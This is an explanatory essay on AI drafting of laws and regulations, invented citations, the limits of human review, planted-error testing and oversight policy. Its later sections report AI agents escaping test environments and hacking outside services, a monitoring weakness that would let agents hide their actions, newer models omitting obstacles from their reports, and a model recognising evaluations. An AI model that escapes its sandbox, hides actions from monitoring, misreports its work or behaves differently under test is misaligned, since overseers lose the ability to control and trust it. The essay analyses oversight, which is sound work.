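A large language model can produce a convincing reference to a study that does not exist. Anyone can look up a study to check that it exists, and a program can do much of that work. Several official documents have still reached the public with references to nonexistent studies.

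In 2024 Alaska's education department published a draft policy on phones in schools that cited nonexistent studies. Deena Bishop, the state's education commissioner, said she had used AI for a first draft and corrected it before the state's board of education met. The news site Alaska Beacon found that some of the false material was still in the version the board considered.

In May 2025 the news site NOTUS found that a White House report on children's health cited at least seven studies that did not appear to exist. One researcher said she had not written the paper attributed to her. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected version, but did not explain how the references got into the report.

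The consulting firm Deloitte charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a report on automated welfare penalties. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report contained invented references. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, but maintained that the report's conclusions still held.

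In the same year, a provincial report on education in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, turned out to cite at least 15 works that nobody could find. One was a film that a university's style guide had made up as a sample citation for students.

In all four cases, outsiders caught the mistakes after publication. These cases don't show that internal reviewers usually miss such mistakes, because the public rarely hears about false references that are removed in time. But the organisations had not checked that their references were real, which takes minutes for each one, so we can't assume they had done the harder work of confirming that the genuine sources supported their claims.

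Judges' offices have made similar mistakes. In July 2025, two American federal judges withdrew decisions that contained false quotations or other serious errors. They later explained that an intern or clerk had used AI and that the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Lawyers in the two cases caught the errors because they had a strong reason to read the decisions closely.

### Why legal mistakes are hard to catch

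In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026), Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, argues that an agency should not use a language model when checking the answer would take as much work as producing it. A lawyer can check a model's claim that a proposed rule is consistent with one court decision by reading that decision. To check a claim that the rule is consistent with every relevant decision, the lawyer would have to search for all of them and repeat most of the work.

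Small error rates matter in long documents. Suppose a proposed rule and its preamble contain 300 statements of fact or law, and an AI model has a 99% chance of getting each one right. On average, three will be wrong. If the mistakes are independent and reviewers catch 80% of them, there is still about a 45% chance that at least one will reach the public.

Proofreading is also a poor way to notice what is missing from a draft. Ascher quotes Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law at Ohio State University: "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." A reviewer can check each sentence about seatbelts without realising that the agency never considered airbags. People who research and write a rule themselves are more likely to discover such alternatives.

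A mistake in a law can stay hidden for years because the faulty words may not matter until a particular case arises. The Affordable Care Act, the American health-insurance law of 2010, offered subsidies to people who bought insurance through an exchange "established by the State". Taken literally, those words excluded millions of people in states that used the federal government's exchange. The Supreme Court decided in 2015 that they could keep their subsidies. People wrote those words without AI, so it is fair to compare AI drafting with human drafting, which also contains mistakes.

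The Transportation Department is also losing staff who could check AI's work, which makes automatic drafting both more attractive and riskier. ProPublica reports that the department's workforce of 57,000 has shrunk by nearly 4,000, or about 7%, during Trump's second term, including more than 100 lawyers. Newhouse (2025) quotes a speaker at a public event who said government was seeing "more of an exodus" than an inflow when it needed people who understood AI.

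Suppose an office has 10 lawyers, each with 1,500 hours a year for reviewing rules. If they receive 50 drafts a year, they can spend 300 hours on each. If AI raises the number of drafts to 150 and two lawyers leave, the remaining eight can spend only 80 hours on each. They could still approve every draft, and the files would show that a lawyer had reviewed it. Automation bias might also make the shorter review less effective.

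### What comments and courts can make up for

The public sometimes knows more than the agency. An airline mechanic may notice that a proposed inspection is impossible, and a manufacturer may have figures that contradict the agency's estimate of costs. But commenters have limited time too. Companies can usually afford lawyers to read every proposal that affects them, while passengers seldom can. Commenters may therefore be quicker to catch a mistake that burdens an industry than one that leaves the public less safe.

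The number of regulatory changes was already high in 2026. The Spokesman-Review's *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline* reports that the administration had completed 752 deregulatory actions since October 2025 and planned another 702. Most of these actions may not involve AI, but they show the size of the workload that AI drafting would add to. OIRA's workload was also growing because agencies that used to make rules independently now had to coordinate them with the White House.

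The law also lets agencies skip the comment period when they have "good cause", for example in an emergency. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to use that exception to repeal regulations they considered unlawful. If an agency used it for a repeal written by AI, people outside the government might not see the text until it was final.

Courts can reverse a bad decision afterwards, but only if somebody sues. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how two DOGE employees used ChatGPT in 2025 to decide which National Endowment for the Humanities grants to cancel. They asked whether each project related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum because the museum wanted to offer visitors an "inclusive" experience. DOGE adopted such answers and cancelled more than 1,400 grants.

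A federal court found the cancellations unconstitutional in May 2026. It rejected the government's attempt to distance itself from ChatGPT's answers, because DOGE's staff had chosen the tool and written the question. Judicial review worked, but it took about a year. The blunt exchange with ChatGPT gave the judge unusually clear evidence of discrimination. Bad reasoning in a regulation with a polished preamble could be harder to detect.

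Jones and Ünel warn in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* that greater efficiency may come with less transparency. The Act is the 1946 law under which courts review regulations. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that agencies generally cannot comply with the Act if they buy a model under the government's rules for commercial products, because those rules do not let them demand enough information about how the model works.

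That conclusion is probably too broad. An agency that uses AI to shorten a paragraph can still explain its decision without knowing how the model produced the wording. The argument is much stronger if the model set the safety limit or determined which evidence counted. Staff might then offer a plausible reason for the result without knowing whether it was the real one.

### The case for AI drafting

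Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, argue that lawmakers can use AI to write better laws. They point out that legislators already depend on staff and lobbyists to draft bills. AI could help legislators with few staff write detailed laws themselves, and could look for loopholes and conflicts with existing law. But they also warn that lobbyists could use the same technology to insert small provisions that benefit their clients.

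Finding conflicts is a promising use because people can check each conflict the model reports. A model might find that two sections of a 900-page bill define "vehicle" differently, and a lawyer could confirm it in a few minutes. The lawyer could not assume that the model had found every conflict, but even an imperfect search would help if it added to the usual review instead of replacing it.

Slow rulemaking also does harm. In 2008 Congress told the Transportation Department to improve drivers' view behind their cars, after drivers had killed children while reversing. The department did not issue its rule requiring rear-view cameras until 2014, and manufacturers had until 2018 to comply fully. The department estimated that the cameras would eventually save 58 to 69 lives a year. But much of the delay came from disputes over cost, which writing a draft in 20 minutes would not have settled.

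Sorting public comments is a better candidate for automation because officials can measure how well a tool does it. The British government's Consult tool groups consultation responses by theme. In 2025 officials tested it on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Its F1 score, compared with officials' judgements, was 0.76. If P is the share of the tool's labels that are correct and R is the share of the correct labels that it finds, then

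F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If precision and recall were equal, about 24 of every 100 labels the tool assigned would be wrong, and it would miss about 24 of every 100 it should have assigned. That may be good enough to identify the most common concerns, because scattered mistakes often leave their ranking unchanged. People also disagree about which theme a response belongs to, so some of the difference may not be due to errors by the tool.

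Consult later sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. They averaged 1.6 seconds per response, so they could have read only a sample closely. A sample is enough to estimate the tool's error rate, and the government learned more from it than the Transportation Department could from a single demonstration.

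An American agency also needs a comment-sorting tool to find rare but important objections. One engineer's letter may contain the objection that persuades a court to strike down a rule, even if 50,000 other people wrote about something else. An F1 score that counts all responses equally would hardly change if the tool missed that letter. Ascher suggests testing such tools on past rulemakings, where the agency already knows which comments mattered. Even if a tool found all 50 significant comments in such a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 6% by the rule of three.

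## Measures meant to keep human review effective

British officials compared Consult's labels with their own, so they knew roughly how often the tool was wrong. An employer can similarly test the people who check a machine's work by giving them output in which the employer already knows where the errors are.

### Planted errors

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, so their ordinary work does not show who would miss one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. The software then tells the screener that the threat was fictional and whether they caught it. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this should improve detection because threats appear more often and screeners get feedback that real bags hardly ever provide. Schwaninger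 and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principle to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested it for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

Laboratory results support the idea. In experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and his colleagues tried several ways of stopping people from becoming too reluctant to report rare targets, and most failed. Short bursts of practice in which targets were common and people got full feedback did work. Afterward, people kept a sensible threshold for reporting targets even when targets were rare and they got no feedback. Eye-tracking studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, so planted threats may also make them search more thoroughly.

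The effect of planted threats on the detection of real ones is much harder to measure, because real ones are so rare. Maguire and Dunn wrote an early plan for the FAA to test whether planted threats improve and maintain the detection of homemade bombs. The scanner raised alarms automatically and screeners decided which bags were harmless, much as people now review AI output. Airports can easily report how many planted threats their staff catch, but a rising score may only mean that staff have learned to recognize the images.

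The frequency of fictional threats also matters. If one bag in 50 contains a fictional threat, threats appear 2% of the time, which is still rare enough to cause the prevalence effect. Mitroff's baggage game suggests that 2% could be much better than almost never, since players did far worse on the very rarest items than on those that appeared more than 1% of the time. But having common items in the same game did not prevent players from doing badly on the rarest ones, so planting guns may do little to help screeners find a type of bomb that the airport's picture library lacks.

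Planted errors are most useful for estimating how many errors reviewers miss, a figure most firms don't have. Suppose a firm hides 50 known errors among an AI system's outputs and its reviewers catch 30. Their estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 74%. If they also found 30 real errors, the outputs probably contained about 30 / 0.6 = 50 real errors, of which the reviewers missed 20. Across the confidence interval, the number missed ranges from about 11 to 37. With 200 planted errors and 120 caught, the interval for the detection rate narrows to about 53% to 67%.

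Judging one reviewer takes longer than judging a department. If one item in 50 contains a planted error, a reviewer has to read 2,500 items to encounter 50 planted errors. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling data until the sample is large enough, and using a large library of images that represents the threats screeners are supposed to find. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, each tester met only one planted command, so the results can be used to estimate the whole group's detection rate, at between about 12% and 16%, but are almost useless for judging any single tester.

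All of these estimates assume that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested images from an international airport on security officers because some of them looked artificial. An officer who has learned to recognise pasted-in pictures will score well but may still miss a real bomb. It is easy to plant a wrong figure or a false reference in a language model's output, but much harder to plant the kind of gap that the Supreme Court found in the airbag decision. The firm also has to remove every planted error before it takes effect, because a test item left in a list of military targets would be worse than most of the mistakes it was meant to reveal.

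### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

Selective review means sending people only the outputs that are uncertain or that would do the most harm if wrong. MASAI used a version of it to decide which mammograms a second radiologist would read. The organisation usually sets a confidence threshold below which a person has to review the output, as in Kreps's proposal for armed forces.

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, 500 of them wrong, and reviewers have time to read 1,000 and catch 80% of the errors in those.

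| | Outputs | Errors | Errors caught if people read only this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 1,000 | 300 | 240 |
| High confidence | 9,000 | 200 | 0, because nobody has time left |

If the reviewers read 1,000 outputs at random instead, they would encounter about 50 errors and catch 40. Sorting by confidence lets them catch six times as many errors in the same time. It also raises the error rate in what they read from 5% to 30%, which should weaken the prevalence effect.

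The 200 errors in the second row are cases in which the system is confident but wrong, and they reach the public without anyone reading them. Confidence is a good guide only if it tracks accuracy, and training can weaken that link. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a set of exam questions before the final stages of training, but much less closely afterwards. Wrong inputs can also cause confident errors. An outdated record, like the one that still listed the school in Minab as a military site, may contain nothing that would lower the system's confidence.

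Suppose an update adds another 300 confident errors. Reviewers won't notice, because their queue looks the same as before. To detect the change, the firm has to read a random sample of the outputs classed as safe. If reviewers read 300 of these 9,000 outputs and recognise 80% of the errors, they would find about five errors before the update and about 13 after it. Reading the sample makes review 30% more expensive, so a firm trying to save money will be tempted to skip it.

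Sorting by confidence alone also ignores the size of the possible loss. A $100,000 payment with a 1% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of $1,000, while a $500 payment with a 30% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of $150. A confidence threshold would send only the second to a person. Multiplying the chance of error by the possible loss fixes this, provided someone can estimate the loss in advance, which is easier for payments than for a line in a regulation.

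AI agents that work for hours on their own usually finish with a written report, which people use to decide what to check. The quality of these reports varies between models. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered Terra, released in late October, more likely than its predecessor to disclose limitations and obstacles honestly. Three weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, both models more often left out obstacles they had met. A firm that had learned to trust Terra's reports would need to test the newer models' reports before relying on them.

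### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps diagnose disease. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
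- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act exempts military systems and leaves most requirements for cars to other laws, so Article 14 would not cover Maven or a robotaxi.

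These duties were to apply from August 2026 for systems such as recruitment software, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission argued that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, The National Law Review reported that month. Until December 2027, employers can adopt recruitment software without meeting Article 14, although data-protection and discrimination laws still apply.

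Article 14 lists things a person must be able to do but sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. A reviewer with a stop button, a manual and an hour's training on automation bias might satisfy an inspector and still approve nearly everything. The training would be a weak safeguard if earlier research is right that neither training nor instructions prevent the bias. But regulators could cite the word "effectively" in the article to ask developers and employers what share of deliberately planted errors their reviewers catch, which would let inspectors check the promised oversight.

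### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks rules like these can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He found that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them.

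A welfare agency whose software wrongly accused one honest claimant in ten of fraud would have to defend that figure if there were no oversight rule. Under such a rule, it could answer that the software only advises and a caseworker decides. But if the caseworker accepts almost every accusation, claimants are no better off, and both the agency and the software company can blame the caseworker. Hindi's *Green* (2025) quotes Green's remarks to the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

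Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price argued in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person may be in the process not only to catch errors but also to give reasons, to treat those affected with dignity, or to take responsibility. A claimant with an unusual story may want to tell it to a person, even one who is poor at spotting the software's mistakes. This is a good argument for keeping people involved, but it does not answer Green's complaint about agencies that count those people as an error check.

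A second reply is that imperfect review is still better than none, as it usually was in Dell'Acqua's model. But Green also compares both with not using the software. If a promise of review persuades an agency to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected, the reviewer has to make up for all the harm the system adds.

Requiring evidence first could delay useful systems for years when it means proving that a car rarely kills, but testing a reviewer takes far less time. A test with two hundred planted errors would measure a reviewer's detection rate to within about seven percentage points, and a busy office could complete it in weeks. Public approval is the weaker part of Green's proposal, because elected bodies can also approve things without knowing how they were made, as Porto Alegre's council did.

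### Outside testers

The FAA relied on Boeing's employees when it certified the 737 MAX, but some AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine them from within. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, ran a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems and found several new weaknesses. AI agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

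Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the law to require such access. His proposal covers risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports all three in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He also agrees with Amodei that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but expects disputes over judgement calls because the science of assessing the risks is immature.

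A legal duty to allow outside evaluation would matter because a company can otherwise stop inviting evaluators whose findings it dislikes. American states have started by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and describe how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. It does not require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

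Even a well-placed tester may get misleading results. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than earlier models of recognising when someone was evaluating it. If a model behaves better during tests than in ordinary use, good test results overstate its reliability. Evaluators inside a company can partly address this problem by examining records of ordinary use.

### Damages and insurance

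Making companies liable for harm works like the charge in the two-firm game, and it does not require an inspector to understand the technology. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval a passage in which Amodei opposes laws that would weaken liability. Amodei thinks AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI legislation. Both men think liability alone is not enough.

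One reason is that a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that would cost other people $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the firm's own expected loss is only $100 million. It would therefore reject a $300 million safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent more than three times that much expected harm.

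A company could also avoid liability by citing its human reviewer as proof of reasonable care, even if the reviewer caught almost nothing. Courts could prevent this by asking for the reviewer's measured detection rate.

Compulsory insurance would let victims recover more than the company owns, and an insurer could charge less to firms that test their reviewers. But insurers set prices from past losses, and early adopters have little loss history. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude claims involving generative AI instead of pricing the risk.

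### The laboratories' pauses in 2026

The simplest way to give reviewers more time is to slow down. Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped the promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* models a race in which the leading team likewise takes fewer precautions when its lead is small, if every team's capability is public.

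Both companies nevertheless paused some training later that year, at first because of security incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company then stopped part of its training and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic, whose models had broken into real organisations during tests, announced in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

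In September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company suspended training of its most capable models for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own closed environments during the pause. The agents found unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October. Without the pause, the company might not have made these repairs so soon.

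OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorisation and how it reported its work to users. Less than two months later, on 17 November, it released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model left obstacles out of its reports more often, and OpenAI was still investigating why at the time of release. GPT-6.2 may still report its work better than the shelved version, but OpenAI had not fully solved the problem behind the delay.

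*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's 30 November announcement of Anthropic's next delay, which did not follow an accident. The company had put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January so that it could improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that Anthropic moved staff to safety work and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

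Outsiders cannot easily confirm any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company kept launching products in the meantime. The delay also did little to slow AI. In Lifland's model, it postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during such a delay, so the next training run can start from better methods. Lifland's estimate does not measure what the security work achieved.

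Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety. He says that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, they tell its rivals, which then take an interest in it. OpenAI's pledge in September to match Anthropic's promise on outside evaluators is consistent with this. Mowshowitz replies that a company trying to lead by example also has to stay near the front of the field, which pushes everyone to go faster.

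Anthropic's new waiting period gives a rough idea of how strong that push is. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading developer, so Anthropic is prepared to wait four to six times as long if its competitors have to wait too. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the longer one by about two months.
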